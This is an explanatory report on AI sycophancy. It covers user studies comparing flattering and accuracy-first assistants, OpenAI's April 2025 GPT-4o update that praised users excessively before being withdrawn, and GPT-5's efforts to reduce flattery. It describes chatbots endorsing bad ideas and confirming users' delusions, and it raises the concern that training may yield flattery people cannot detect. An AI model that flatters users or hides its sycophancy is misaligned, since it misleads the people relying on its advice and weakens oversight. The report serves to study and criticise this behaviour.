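In the same study that found users less satisfied with an accuracy-first assistant, Naveed and Fain also tested the default GPT-5.4-mini and two more agreeable versions, one mildly sycophantic and one strongly so. The mild version affirmed what was reasonable in the user's view before gently raising any concerns. They instructed the strong version never to tell users they were wrong and to give way whenever users objected.

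The researchers compared all four assistants on published tests before giving them to people. One was the test in which a simulated user presses for a wrong answer. Another measured how often the assistant accepted the assumptions built into a request for advice or a statement of opinion. A third used 1,591 pairs of posts, each pair describing one conflict from opposite sides, and counted how often the assistant told both parties they were not at fault.

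| Assistant | Correct after pressure | Accepted the user's assumptions | Cleared both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy-first | 81.9% | 20% | 19% |
| Default | 59.6% | 50% | 25% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | 59% | 41% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | 72% | 63% |

Without pressure, all four assistants scored between 53% and 54% on general knowledge questions, so under pressure the strongly sycophantic one abandoned answers it could get right.

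The 200 people in the policy discussions, each of whom talked to one of the four assistants, liked the sycophantic versions no more than the default. The reported estimates imply that satisfaction, on a five-point scale, was 0.17 points lower with the mild version than with the default and 0.12 points lower with the strong one. For respect, the strong version scored 0.03 points higher than the default and the mild one 0.07 lower. All these differences are small enough to be due to chance.

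People rated an assistant that abandons nine in ten correct answers about as highly as the default, so its extreme deference had little effect on its appeal. However, they probably never saw its worst behaviour, because the policy questions were largely matters of judgement.

The email-writing study, with 198 people, also gives users no reason to pay for flattery. Average quality scores rose by 0.24 points with the strongly sycophantic assistant, 0.29 with the default and 0.32 with the mildly sycophantic one, and after adjustment the final emails were similar in quality. Naveed and Fain measured satisfaction only in the discussion study, so the writing results don't show which assistant people liked.

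One test also suggests that the default had little room to become more flattering. When users said they really liked a piece of work, the default's feedback became more positive in 95% of the comparisons with a clear result, slightly more often than the two sycophantic versions' feedback did (92% and 90%).

### Why other experiments found that people prefer agreement

These results seem to contradict the studies in which people preferred an agreeable assistant. Mullainathan and Shleifer's model of news readers shows how both findings can be true. A café owner might think her plan deserves 8 out of 10 when it deserves 4. If she dislikes distortion and contradiction equally, she will like a score of 6 best.

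A researcher who offers her a choice between a 4 and a 6 will conclude that she prefers agreement. Another, who offers a 6 and an 8, will conclude that she doesn't want any more of it. Both will be right about the same customer. The experiments differ in much the same way in which assistants they offered:

| Experiment | Less agreeable than the default | Default | More agreeable than the default | What people preferred |
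|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, live chats | Yes | Close equivalent | No | The close equivalent of the default |
| Rathje and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Validation over challenge |
| Ibrahim and colleagues, choice study | Yes, two versions | No | Probably | The sycophantic assistant |
| Naveed and Fain | Yes | Yes | Yes, two versions | Any of the others over accuracy-first |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | No | Yes | Yes | The default, by a small margin |

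The most direct evidence that people choose sycophancy comes from Ibrahim and colleagues. They had 500 people briefly discuss a personal problem with each of three unlabelled assistants, all built on GPT-4o, and then say which one they would most want to keep talking to. One assistant affirmed the user's views, one was neutral and one challenged them. The sycophantic assistant received 54.6% of the choices, compared with the third expected by chance.

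However, the neutral assistant was much less agreeable than an ordinary product. Language models lean towards agreement even without being told to, so the researchers added a second step to remove any validating or affirming language from its replies. The study shows that most people prefer affirmation to a conversation stripped of it, but not that they would prefer the sycophantic assistant to ordinary GPT-4o.

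The choice of task also matters. Someone estimating a tax bill wants only the right number, while someone asking for advice about a breakup may also want comfort, and so may value agreement. Conlon and Schwardmann point out that sycophancy may have stronger effects in areas closer to people's identity or pride. Their demand figures average over all 30 decisions, so a preference for more agreement in some could cancel out a dislike of it in others.

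None of these experiments compared current default models with more agreeable ones for personal advice. Cheng and colleagues tested nothing more agreeable than current products, and Ibrahim and colleagues did not include a default. A company therefore could not learn from these studies whether more flattery would attract people who bring their relationship problems to a chatbot. This is a large gap because personal advice is also where customers are least able to check what they hear.

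The results also depend on which questions researchers ask. In Conlon and Schwardmann's study, extra sycophancy lowered ratings of usefulness twice as much as ratings of enjoyment. In the choice study by Ibrahim and colleagues, people who picked the sycophantic assistant were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. Researchers who ask only about usefulness may therefore miss much of sycophancy's appeal, and those who ask only which assistant people want to keep talking to may overestimate how much people value a sycophantic assistant's advice.

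Usefulness and comfort are hard to separate in personal conversations, though. In their three-week study, Ibrahim and colleagues had people discuss possibly unwise choices they were considering, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship. People who talked to the sycophantic assistant rated the conversations as more helpful than those who talked to the neutral one did. Someone who feels relieved after a conversation may reasonably call it helpful, even if the advice was poor.

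Some participants could also notice mistakes more easily than others. Those estimating a tax bill could do some of the arithmetic themselves and spot a chatbot that offered only encouragement, while those describing a quarrel with a sister had nothing to check the chatbot's verdict against. This might explain why support for extra sycophancy fell slightly on the economic decisions, and it fits Carro's earlier finding that people trusted a sycophantic assistant less when they could check its facts. But the economic decisions were also less emotional, and participants rated the chats before most of them could know how their choices had turned out, so the comparison can't separate the effect of checking from the effect of the subject.

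### Clumsy flattery and small samples

These results could mean that users like roughly as much agreement as current models give them, so they resist having less and gain nothing from having more. Two other explanations would produce similar results, but they have very different implications for what companies will do.

The first possibility is that users would enjoy more agreement, but the researchers added it badly. Conlon and Schwardmann created their sycophantic chatbot with one line of instructions, and their published sample conversations suggest that this made its advice less informative. In one task, three people each put money into a shared fund, which grows by 20% before they divide it equally. The default chatbot told one participant that she would get back only 40 cents of every dollar she contributed, although the group as a whole would gain. The more sycophantic chatbot told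 another participant, who was leaning towards giving little, that trusting his instincts was sensible, and didn't explain the payoffs.

These are only two conversations, but the overall figures are consistent with them. Both chatbots wrote about 160 to 170 words per conversation, and the sycophantic one used fewer of its arguments to challenge the user. People may have wanted the missing information without minding the agreement. A company could try to supply both information and agreement. It could also use millions of ratings to train a model toward whatever flattery people like, which a researcher can't do with a single instruction. The mathematics of preference training showed that raters who dislike clumsy flattery can still teach a model to flatter skilfully.

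People can recognise heavy flattery. In tests of *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, they rated highly sycophantic chatbots an average of 2.3 standard deviations higher for sycophancy than restrained ones. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes ChatGPT users who thought it lost credibility by accepting every correction, and others who valued its affirmation as a kind of therapy. Obvious flattery may drive away the first group without doing much more for the second.

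However, clumsiness can't explain all the results. In the economic experiment, the more sycophantic chatbot made people more certain of their decisions than the default did, which would be odd if they had noticed the sycophancy and discounted what it told them. The strongly sycophantic assistant built by Naveed and Fain used very crude flattery, yet people rated it no worse than the default. The mild version in the same study was much subtler and did no better.

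The second explanation is that the experiments were too small to detect a liking for extra agreement. This is a serious problem for Naveed and Fain, who had only about 50 people per assistant. The differences they report have margins of error of about a quarter of a point or more in each direction. In Cheng and colleagues' live chats, the agreeable assistant scored 0.46 points higher for quality on a seven-point scale, or about 0.3 points on a five-point one. Naveed and Fain could easily have missed a preference of that size. People also gave the default an average of 4.41 out of 5 for satisfaction, so even a much better-liked assistant could have scored only slightly higher.

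Too little data is a poor explanation for the lack of demand for more agreement in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment. They analysed about 10,000 conversations, and the average ratings of 3.5 left plenty of room for higher scores. The estimated effect on usefulness is negative across its whole margin of error. Answers to the question about using the same chatbot again also showed that people preferred GPT-5.2 to GPT-4o, so that question could pick up a difference in quality.

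Neither study shows exactly how much agreement users prefer. In the economic experiment, 62% of the default chatbot's arguments supported the user, compared with 77% of the other chatbot's. If people have a favourite level and like a chatbot less the further it is from that level in either direction, a preference for the default shows only that their favourite is below the midpoint between the two chatbots, about 70%. It could be 66%, slightly more than they get now, or 50%, since no participant could try a more balanced chatbot.

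Finding the level of agreement users like most would require testing several levels. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) did this for a related trait in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They varied how strongly a model tried to build a relationship with the user, for example by joking, claiming to have feelings and showing personal interest. They adjusted the numbers the model computes internally as it writes, which allowed much finer control than written instructions. Each of 2,028 British adults then talked to one of five versions every weekday for four weeks.

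People liked moderately relationship-seeking versions best and reacted less favourably to the most intense ones. This is good evidence that people can have a preferred level of a socially pleasing trait and that companies can exceed it. But the trait tested was friendliness and sociability, and a very sociable model can still tell a user that she is wrong. The same method would work for agreement, and would be less clumsy than a one-line instruction.

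The appeal of the relationship-seeking versions also faded. In the first conversation, people rated them 11 points more engaging than the cold and formal ones on a 0-to-100 scale, but by the twentieth the difference was 4 points. Kirk and colleagues conclude that short tests overestimate how much people will like such behaviour in the long run. The appeal of agreement may not fade in the same way, because people who talked to a sycophantic assistant in the three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues felt increasingly understood by it.

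### Why people may prefer a less accurate assistant

Even if users have a preferred level of agreement and companies have found it, that level may not be the most accurate. The café owner who likes a 6 best rejects an 8 as too flattering, but the 6 is still two points too generous. Someone who knew only that she had rejected the 8 might wrongly conclude that she didn't want any flattery.

The study by Naveed and Fain suggests how much accuracy a company could lose by relying on satisfaction scores alone. Such a company would have kept the default assistant, although the accuracy-first assistant gave the right answer under pressure 22 percentage points more often.

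Part of that loss may be avoidable. The accuracy-first assistant had instructions to skip unnecessary praise and to correct users directly, and people may have disliked its bluntness more than being contradicted. If so, a company could make the assistant more tactful and keep most of the gain in accuracy. But if people disliked the contradiction itself, more tact would not remove the whole loss.

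Users also can't easily tell when an assistant has become too agreeable. In the economic experiment, the more sycophantic chatbot made people more certain of their decisions, with no sign that the decisions were better. A customer who judges advice by how sure she feels afterwards will overvalue advice from such a chatbot. Her ratings will then reflect the level of agreement that feels best at the time, which may be higher than the level she would choose after seeing the results.

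A single preferred level of agreement is an average over very different people. In the choice study by Ibrahim and colleagues, 45% of participants picked one of the two less agreeable assistants, and those who picked the challenging one were more likely than those who picked the sycophantic one to say that it gave the most objective advice. A company that offers everyone the same product will therefore disappoint some users. A company that adapts its product to each user could give more candour to people who reward candour and more flattery to people who reward flattery. The average level of flattery might then stay the same while the most easily flattered users got far more of it.

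If a company's chatbot is already as agreeable as its customers like best, making it more or less agreeable would lose some approval. Competition would then discourage both extreme flattery and greater candour. This could change if customers found out how agreeable advice had harmed them. If bad experiences taught the café owner to dislike distortion three times as much as she dislikes contradiction, the score she likes best would fall from 6 to 5, which is still one point higher than the truth.

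## The GPT-4o update of April 2025 and its withdrawal

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, more agreeable. The new version praised users so extravagantly that OpenAI withdrew it within days. This episode is closer to a real market test than the experiments, in which volunteers mostly tried a sycophantic assistant for a few minutes on tasks that researchers had set. The GPT-4o update reached people who were asking their own questions, some of them paying subscribers.

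Most of the facts come from three accounts. The first is OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short post from the week of the withdrawal. The second is a longer OpenAI post from 2 May, which also describes how the company trains its models. The third is *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Some spoke with the company's approval, and others spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs. It matters who made each claim, because OpenAI had an obvious interest in presenting the episode as an honest mistake, and some of the anonymous employees may have been on the losing side of an argument.

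### Counting who comes back

OpenAI began as a research organisation, and its staff used to judge a product by whether the technology impressed people. Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, had worked at the consumer technology companies Dropbox and Instacart and wanted usage figures. He told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that in early 2023 OpenAI hired an audience measurement company, which it later bought, to track how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. He said this was controversial because some colleagues couldn't see why it mattered whether people used the product.

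By April 2025, according to the same investigation, the rate at which people came back daily or weekly had become an important measure of success. Return rates can reveal problems that thumbs-up ratings miss, such as when someone gives a compliment a thumbs-up but later stops using the chatbot because it isn't useful to her. But they also rise when people come back for more compliments.

OpenAI already had a reason to be careful with such figures. In autumn 2024, its safety researchers and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology analysed survey answers from more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people who used the chatbot daily for a month. On average, the people who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Unhappy people may turn to a chatbot more often, so this doesn't show that heavy use harmed anyone, but it does mean that a company can't treat heavy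 use as proof that a customer is doing well.

Other signs had come in March, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders received puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the reporters that these emails alerted the company to behaviour it hadn't seen before.

*Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 137,154 posts from the main Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Posts about using ChatGPT for therapy and posts about feeling attached to it both began to rise around the release of GPT-4o in May 2024, almost a year before the update. The paper also presents a monitoring method that could have detected the growth by October 2024. The study doesn't show that the model was flattering anyone in 2024, because attachment is different from sycophancy and people post about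 what they find worth posting. But it fits OpenAI's admission that people had started to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which the company hadn't seen as much a year earlier.

### What changed in the training

Before the April update, ChatGPT's users had a version from late March that OpenAI staff called GG. It was probably the model that the software developer Simon Willison described in *GPT-4o got another update in ChatGPT* (2025), since the dates match. Willison noted that the model had just reached second place, behind Google's Gemini 2.5, on LMArena, a leaderboard based on visitors' votes.

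To make an update, OpenAI tests many small adjustments separately and then combines them in a single model. The adjustments considered for April included better use of user feedback, improvements to ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, and more recent data. For the feedback work, the company added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It says this signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

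Each change looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that the thumbs data probably amplified the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. The company had also seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. It called all of this an early assessment. Hill and Valentino-DeVries explain the problem more simply, reporting that OpenAI's teams found they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

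A constructed example shows how several harmless changes can add up to a harmful one. As in the earlier examples of preference training, a chatbot starts by praising half of the weak business plans it sees, and training multiplies the odds of praise by e^(reward gap / 0.1). The primary signal gives a candid answer 0.20 more reward than praise. Engineers then make three changes for good reasons, and each happens to add 0.08 to the reward for praise.

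| Changes adopted | Reward for praise minus reward for candour | Weak plans praised after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.20 | 12% |
| Any one | −0.12 | 23% |
| Any two | −0.04 | 40% |
| All three | +0.04 | 60% |

Candour still scores higher than praise after any two of the changes, and falls behind only after all of them. These numbers are invented, because OpenAI's posts don't give the weights of its signals or explain what the primary one measured. The example also shows why testing the changes separately isn't enough. Measuring flattery would have shown it nearly doubling after a single change, but a team that tested only coding, mathematics and user approval might have recorded three improvements.

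It is unclear how new the use of thumbs data was. Willison was surprised that OpenAI appeared to be using it in this way for the first time, since the company had been collecting the clicks for a couple of years. But OpenAI's earlier post describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as a normal part of how it teaches its models to behave. Both could be right if the company had previously used the clicks less directly. If it had long trained on them, the mistake in April was relying on them too heavily, and earlier versions of ChatGPT may have become somewhat flattering in the same way.

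### The decision to launch

Engineers made many versions of the April update and kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. OpenAI then gave these to some of its users in an A/B test, and the best performer was a version that staff called HH. The evidence in front of the company before the launch was as follows:

| Check | Result | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests, which put set questions to the model | Generally good | OpenAI |
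| Users' opinions in the A/B test | They seemed to like the new model | OpenAI, and four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries |
| Return visits in the A/B test | Users of HH were more likely to come back daily | The same four employees |
| Hands-on testing by staff | Some expert testers thought the model felt "slightly off" | OpenAI |
| Review by the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone | HH was too eager to prolong conversations and validate users | A member of that team, to Hill and Valentino-DeVries |
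| Launch test for sycophancy | There wasn't one | OpenAI |

OpenAI says it launched the model because of positive signals from users and that this was "the wrong call". The anonymous employees describe much the same choice, but the two accounts differ on what testers had warned about. According to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and some testers worried more about a change in tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for tone had opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI may be referring only to its formal process, but if the employees are right, the team best placed to notice the problem had done so.

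The good result in the A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked, because OpenAI judges these tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks and had just trained the model on such clicks. A model trained to get thumbs-up will tend to get more of them, whether or not it has become more useful.

The increase in daily return is harder to dismiss, since nothing in the three accounts suggests that OpenAI had trained HH on return visits. But the evidence for it comes from four unnamed employees, and neither they nor the company gave a figure. The size matters because an increase of 5% would have very different commercial implications from one of 0.1%. OpenAI described the number of users in the test as small, but the accounts don't give that number or the length of the test.

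OpenAI could easily have tested for sycophancy, for instance by submitting bad plans and counting how often the model praised them. Its published rules for model behaviour already discouraged sycophancy, and Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022. OpenAI was researching related problems such as emotional reliance but hadn't yet made that research part of the launch process. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users, and excessive praise of ordinary users didn't fall into that category. The company had started counting return visits about two years before the update, which suggests that it gave user retention a higher priority than preventing sycophancy.

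Outsiders also had little evidence for judging the update. Neowin (2025) reported at the launch that OpenAI had published no updated benchmark results for the new version, because the improvements were harder to quantify.

### From launch to withdrawal

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. Altman announced that the company had "improved both intelligence and personality". According to The Decoder's report on the launch, he also admitted that the model "glazes too much", slang for flattering people, and promised a fix. His admission seems at odds with OpenAI's later statement that it hadn't caught the problem before launch, though he could have learned of it from the first users' reactions.

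Complaints spread quickly on social media. One user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Sharon Goldman, a reporter at *Fortune*, describes a milder experience in Goldman (2025), *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*. ChatGPT called her ideas for an outline "amazing" and "a game-changer". She enjoyed the praise until she began to wonder whether it would ever tell her an idea was second-rate.

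OpenAI watched early usage and feedback over the weekend and had concluded by Sunday 27 April that the model wasn't behaving as expected. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the hidden instructions that accompany every conversation. A hacker who calls himself Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the old and new wording, and Goldman reports what he posted. The old instructions told ChatGPT to match the user's "vibe" and tone, while the new ones told it to be direct and avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". If his copies are genuine, part of the flattery may have come from a written instruction, which OpenAI could change in minutes without retraining the model.

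On Monday 28 April OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. On Tuesday Altman said the company had finished for free users and was still working on it for paying subscribers, according to MacRumors' *ChatGPT's Excessive Flattery Prompts OpenAI to Roll Back Update* (2025).

OpenAI restored GG, the late March version, which it described as having "more balanced behavior". But Altman had posted that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries count GG as one of those updates. They report that OpenAI kept GG because reverting to an earlier version would have meant losing GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

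OpenAI's decision to restore GG is in some ways more informative than its launch of HH. It released HH without measuring how sycophantic it was, but restored GG after its chief executive had publicly complained about the flattery. The company was evidently willing to accept some sycophancy in exchange for better technical work. Customers who check their code may therefore have helped keep a flattering model available to customers who wanted help with their marriages, because both groups used the same model. A company selling a separate product for each purpose wouldn't have faced that trade-off.

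A version of GPT-4o remained ChatGPT's default model until August, when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5, which was less validating. By November the *Times* had found nearly 50 people who had suffered mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. The reporting can't establish how many of these crises would have happened anyway. Some people talked to the chatbot for hours every day as it confirmed their delusions, and they would have looked like satisfied customers in a count of daily users.

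### Did users reward the flattery?

One reading of the episode is that the market rewarded sycophancy, since users preferred HH and came back to it more often. This would be important evidence because HH presumably competed against GG, the version already in use, which was already too flattering by Altman's own account. Conlon and Schwardmann found that extra sycophancy made people slightly less inclined to choose a chatbot again, but the A/B test seems to show the opposite with real customers.

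The two results may not conflict, because HH differed from GG in several ways. OpenAI had also worked on HH's memory, data and technical skills, and people may have come back because it remembered their projects or solved more of their equations. Conlon and Schwardmann isolated the effect of flattery by holding everything else constant, whereas OpenAI wanted to find out which version people liked best overall.

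Another possibility is that flattery did win users over, and Conlon and Schwardmann missed the effect because their version of it was clumsier. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that a series of updates in early 2025 increased the use of ChatGPT and made it behave more like a friend and confidant. They give no figures for the increase, and they don't separate the effect of the friendlier manner from the effect of the updates' other changes.

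Even a large increase in use wouldn't show that flattery made money, because most ChatGPT users paid nothing and OpenAI wasn't yet selling advertisements there. The test is even weaker evidence about business customers. Neowin reported that developers couldn't yet use the update in their own products. The Decoder believed that OpenAI's developer service did offer the latest ChatGPT model, but added that OpenAI was promoting a different series, GPT-4.1, to developers who wanted more stability.

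### Did the public punish it?

The episode can also be read the opposite way, as the market punishing sycophancy, because complaints forced OpenAI to retreat within four days. It does show that flattery can damage a company's reputation. But Gentzkow and Shapiro's theory suggests that a seller can pander more safely when customers don't see what it tells other people. Users removed some of that protection by posting screenshots of their private conversations. Their examples were also absurd enough for anyone to judge, since people could tell that a soggy cereal café was a bad idea without opening one.

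But public complaints don't necessarily mean lost sales. None of the three accounts reports that people cancelled subscriptions, moved to a rival or used ChatGPT less that weekend. They had little time to do so, since only about one in seven monthly subscribers would have reached a renewal date between the launch and the end of the rollback.

The people who complained may also not have been typical of ChatGPT's users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries call them OpenAI's "most vocal users", and OpenAI said it had 500 million weekly users at the time. If 10,000 people had posted complaints, they would have been 0.002% of users, and newspapers would still have covered the story. The other users might have agreed with the complaints, liked the compliments or noticed nothing.

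Complaints don't always push a company towards candour, either. In the Reddit posts that Dai and colleagues studied, 3.0% of all posts complained of a recent decline in quality, compared with 6.6% of posts about feeling attached to ChatGPT. Attached users seem especially sensitive to changes in the model, and some might object loudly to a colder one. A company that responds to whoever complains most could therefore make its model either more candid or more agreeable.

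The return to GG is the main reason to doubt that public pressure solved the problem. After the complaints, OpenAI withdrew a version whose flattery had become ridiculous and restored one whose flattery was less conspicuous. GG had been in use for about a month without provoking a comparable revolt, and it may have been more dangerous because users who don't notice flattery won't discount it. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Goldman that training carries a similar risk, because a company that tells a model not to be sycophantic might instead teach it not to be sycophantic "when it'll be obvious". Cotra had raised the same worry in 2021.

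### Was short-term feedback to blame?

OpenAI's third explanation was that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and hadn't fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. On this view, the company's interests and its customers' agree in the long run, and its mistake was to measure too early.

That is plausible for the thumbs data, because a user who rates each answer as it arrives can't report the cumulative effect of flattery. Someone who enjoys one compliment may be irritated by the tenth in an afternoon. People in the A/B test also had no reason to suspect that the model had changed. Once the flattery became a public joke, the same compliment may have sounded insincere to people who would have enjoyed it a week earlier.

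Whether a longer test would have produced a different result depends on how users respond to flattery over months. Suppose that a flattering version at first brings back 3% more people than the old one, but then loses an extra 0.5% of its remaining users every week as they discover that its advice was bad. After two weeks it is still 2% ahead, so a short A/B test would favour it. It falls behind after about six weeks, and after a year it has 21% fewer users than the old version. In this case, better measurement would have saved OpenAI from a costly mistake.

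Now suppose that flattered users become attached and leave less often than others. A longer test would make the flattering version look even better. The company would then have learned that sycophancy is profitable, and its only reasons to stop would be concern for its users, its reputation or the law. Existing research doesn't settle which case is right, since the month-long study by Kirk and colleagues points towards the first and the three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues towards the second.

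HH can't settle the question because OpenAI withdrew it from general use after a few days. GG was in service for longer, but the accounts don't mention a comparison group that stayed on an older model, and without one nobody could separate GG's effect from everything else that changed that year. ChatGPT's growth doesn't help much either, because its weekly audience rose from 500 million in April to about 800 million by the autumn, while the default model was first more sycophantic and then less so.

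The most useful evidence would be OpenAI's records of how many people in each group of the A/B test returned, subscribed and cancelled over the following months, broken down by what they used ChatGPT for. Flattery might raise renewals among people seeking comfort and lower them among programmers, and a total for all users would hide both effects. The company's two posts and the *Times* investigation do not include this data.

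Short-term measurement also can't explain the whole failure, because OpenAI had better information before the launch. Its expert testers tried the model and thought something was wrong, without needing months of retention figures, but the company chose to follow users' reactions over the testers' judgement. Commercial incentives probably influenced that choice, since success had come to mean keeping users, but a charity that relied on the same test could have made the same mistake.

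### What OpenAI promised to change

OpenAI announced a long list of reforms in its two posts. It said that it would:

- give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction when it collects and uses feedback, and refine its training and system prompts to discourage sycophancy;
- add tests for sycophancy to its launch process, and improve its offline tests and A/B tests more generally;
- treat faults such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even if it can't measure them precisely and the A/B test looks good;
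- take hands-on testing more seriously, and sometimes invite volunteers to try a model before its release;
- give users more control, including a choice of several default personalities, and look for ways to let the wider public influence how ChatGPT behaves;
- announce even small updates and explain their known limitations.

The power to block a launch is the most important of these because it addresses the decision that went wrong. Under that rule, the testers' doubts could have stopped HH despite its popularity. But the company still decides when to apply the rule, and the pressure to ignore it will be greatest when a model is most popular. Tests for sycophancy would make the rule harder to ignore if they detect subtle agreement as well as gushing praise.

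The promise to value long-term satisfaction is harder to assess. It would do little or nothing to reduce sycophancy unless people eventually became dissatisfied with flattery. A choice of personalities could reduce sycophancy or increase it, since it would let people ask for either candour or constant approval. Sanmi Koyejo, a computer scientist at Stanford University, told Goldman that fully addressing sycophancy would probably require substantial changes to how companies develop and train models.

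In August 2025 OpenAI said it had changed how it used feedback and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness, but it didn't explain how. In December Altman was urging his staff to make "better use of user signals" and wanted OpenAI at the top of leaderboards such as LMArena, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report described in Tangermann's *Details Emerge on Sam Altman's Panic Sweats*. Tangermann took this as a return to the methods that had produced the flattery. Altman's phrase could equally describe a more careful use of the same data, since a company needs some signals from users to learn whether they are satisfied in the long term.

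## Product decisions since the withdrawal

OpenAI released GPT-5 as ChatGPT's new default model on 7 August 2025, three months after promising to test for sycophancy before each launch. The release showed whether the company could reduce flattery when it tried, and how customers, many of whom had been talking to GPT-4o for more than a year, would react.

### A default model that flatters less

After the April withdrawal, OpenAI had mainly relied on rewriting the system prompt, which is easy to change but affects answers less than further training does. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a stronger method, in which OpenAI scored the model's answers for sycophancy in conversations resembling real use and used the score as a reward signal. This resembles the correction Shapira and colleagues had derived mathematically, which subtracts reward from answers that endorse a false claim.

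On a fixed set of test messages, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 for sycophancy, GPT-5's fast model scored 0.052, and its slower reasoning model scored 0.040. In early A/B tests, sycophantic replies were 69% less common with the fast model than with GPT-4o among free users, and 75% less common among paying users. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so the 69% fall could be from 10% of replies to about 3%, or from 1% to about 0.3%.

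OpenAI made all these measurements itself, and a model trained to lower a sycophancy score will tend to do well on similar tests. The results from real conversations are more convincing, but they also depend on how OpenAI identified flattery. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a review of the launch, thought the fast model's sycophancy "still isn't great". Another part of the review, posted on the forum LessWrong, grants that subtler flattery is a large improvement for now, but warns that training against visible flattery may eventually produce flattery people can't detect, which would be more dangerous.

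GPT-5 also made fewer false statements. By OpenAI's count, the fast model's share of factual claims containing an error was 26% lower than GPT-4o's, and its share of replies with at least one major error was 44% lower. OpenAI says coding and writing improved too, so the company could evidently reduce both flattery and falsehood without giving up those abilities. After April, it had a commercial reason to attempt this, because ChatGPT's flattery had become a public joke.

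User approval still influenced the new system. Software called a router chose whether the fast model or the reasoning model answered each message, and OpenAI kept training it on which answers people preferred, when they switched models and whether answers were correct. A user who disliked being corrected could therefore still affect the product, but user preference was only one of several signals.

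### The protest over GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on the day it launched GPT-5. This caused the largest user backlash in the company's history, according to Platformer's *My dinner with Altman*, which describes a dinner a week later where Altman and other executives answered reporters' questions. By then, OpenAI had restored older models for paying users. Altman admitted that the company had "screwed some things up" by assuming that nearly everyone would welcome an upgrade. He also said that only a very small percentage of users had intense relationships with particular models.

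In the accounts cited here, the protesters complained mostly about lost warmth, and none asked for a chatbot that agrees with bad ideas. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that users told OpenAI GPT-5 was colder and that they felt they had lost a friend. In a later post, OpenAI (2026) said that some subscribers preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth" and others needed more time to move work such as brainstorming to a new model.

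Agreement may still have mattered to these customers. The experiments suggest that some people mistake flattery for an objective opinion, so they won't say they want flattery. GPT-4o was warmer and more sycophantic than its replacement, GPT-5, so customers lost some warmth and some flattery at the same time. To learn which they missed, OpenAI would have had to offer a third model with GPT-4o's warmth and GPT-5's candour.

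OpenAI restored GPT-4o only for paying users. It may simply have wanted to limit the cost of running an extra model, but the decision gave people who were attached to GPT-4o a reason to subscribe. None of the accounts includes the number of subscriptions gained or kept as a result.

Developers reacted differently. Altman said at the dinner that revenue from the API, which developers use to build OpenAI's models into their own products, roughly doubled in the 48 hours after the launch. Much of that may have been developers trying out a new model, and they were probably more interested in its coding ability than its candour. Still, the increase meant OpenAI couldn't treat the protest by some consumers as the view of all its customers.

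### A target of 5% more daily users

In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all staff. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that he said the company was facing the greatest competitive pressure in its history and that the new, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

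Only two months after the launch of a less validating model, the head of the product was complaining about its appeal. If the employees' account is accurate, people inside OpenAI saw reducing sycophancy as bad for business. They may have been wrong. The employees didn't report any figures on lost users, and people might have found GPT-5 disappointing because it was colder, rivals had improved, or the launch had been chaotic. The company could also have pursued the target without flattery, by making ChatGPT faster or better at searching the web.

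OpenAI calls its aim "healthy engagement" and still treats return visits as a sign that ChatGPT is useful.

*ChatGPT's memory could turn personal details into ads*, an article in The Decoder, summarises a more serious claim from the news outlet The Information. The Information reported that growth targets had begun to influence OpenAI's researchers and that engagement metrics were taking precedence in post-training, the stage at which a company tunes a model's behaviour towards users. OpenAI reportedly wanted people to log in daily instead of weekly or monthly, and some employees objected to what they called "engagement farming". The Decoder's summary includes no reply from OpenAI.

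In April, OpenAI chose between finished models by their return rates. If The Information is right, it later shaped the models themselves to raise those rates, as Chai's developers had openly done with their companion app. OpenAI's public statements that it doesn't optimise for time spent in ChatGPT don't contradict the report, because a user can return every day and stay for only two minutes.

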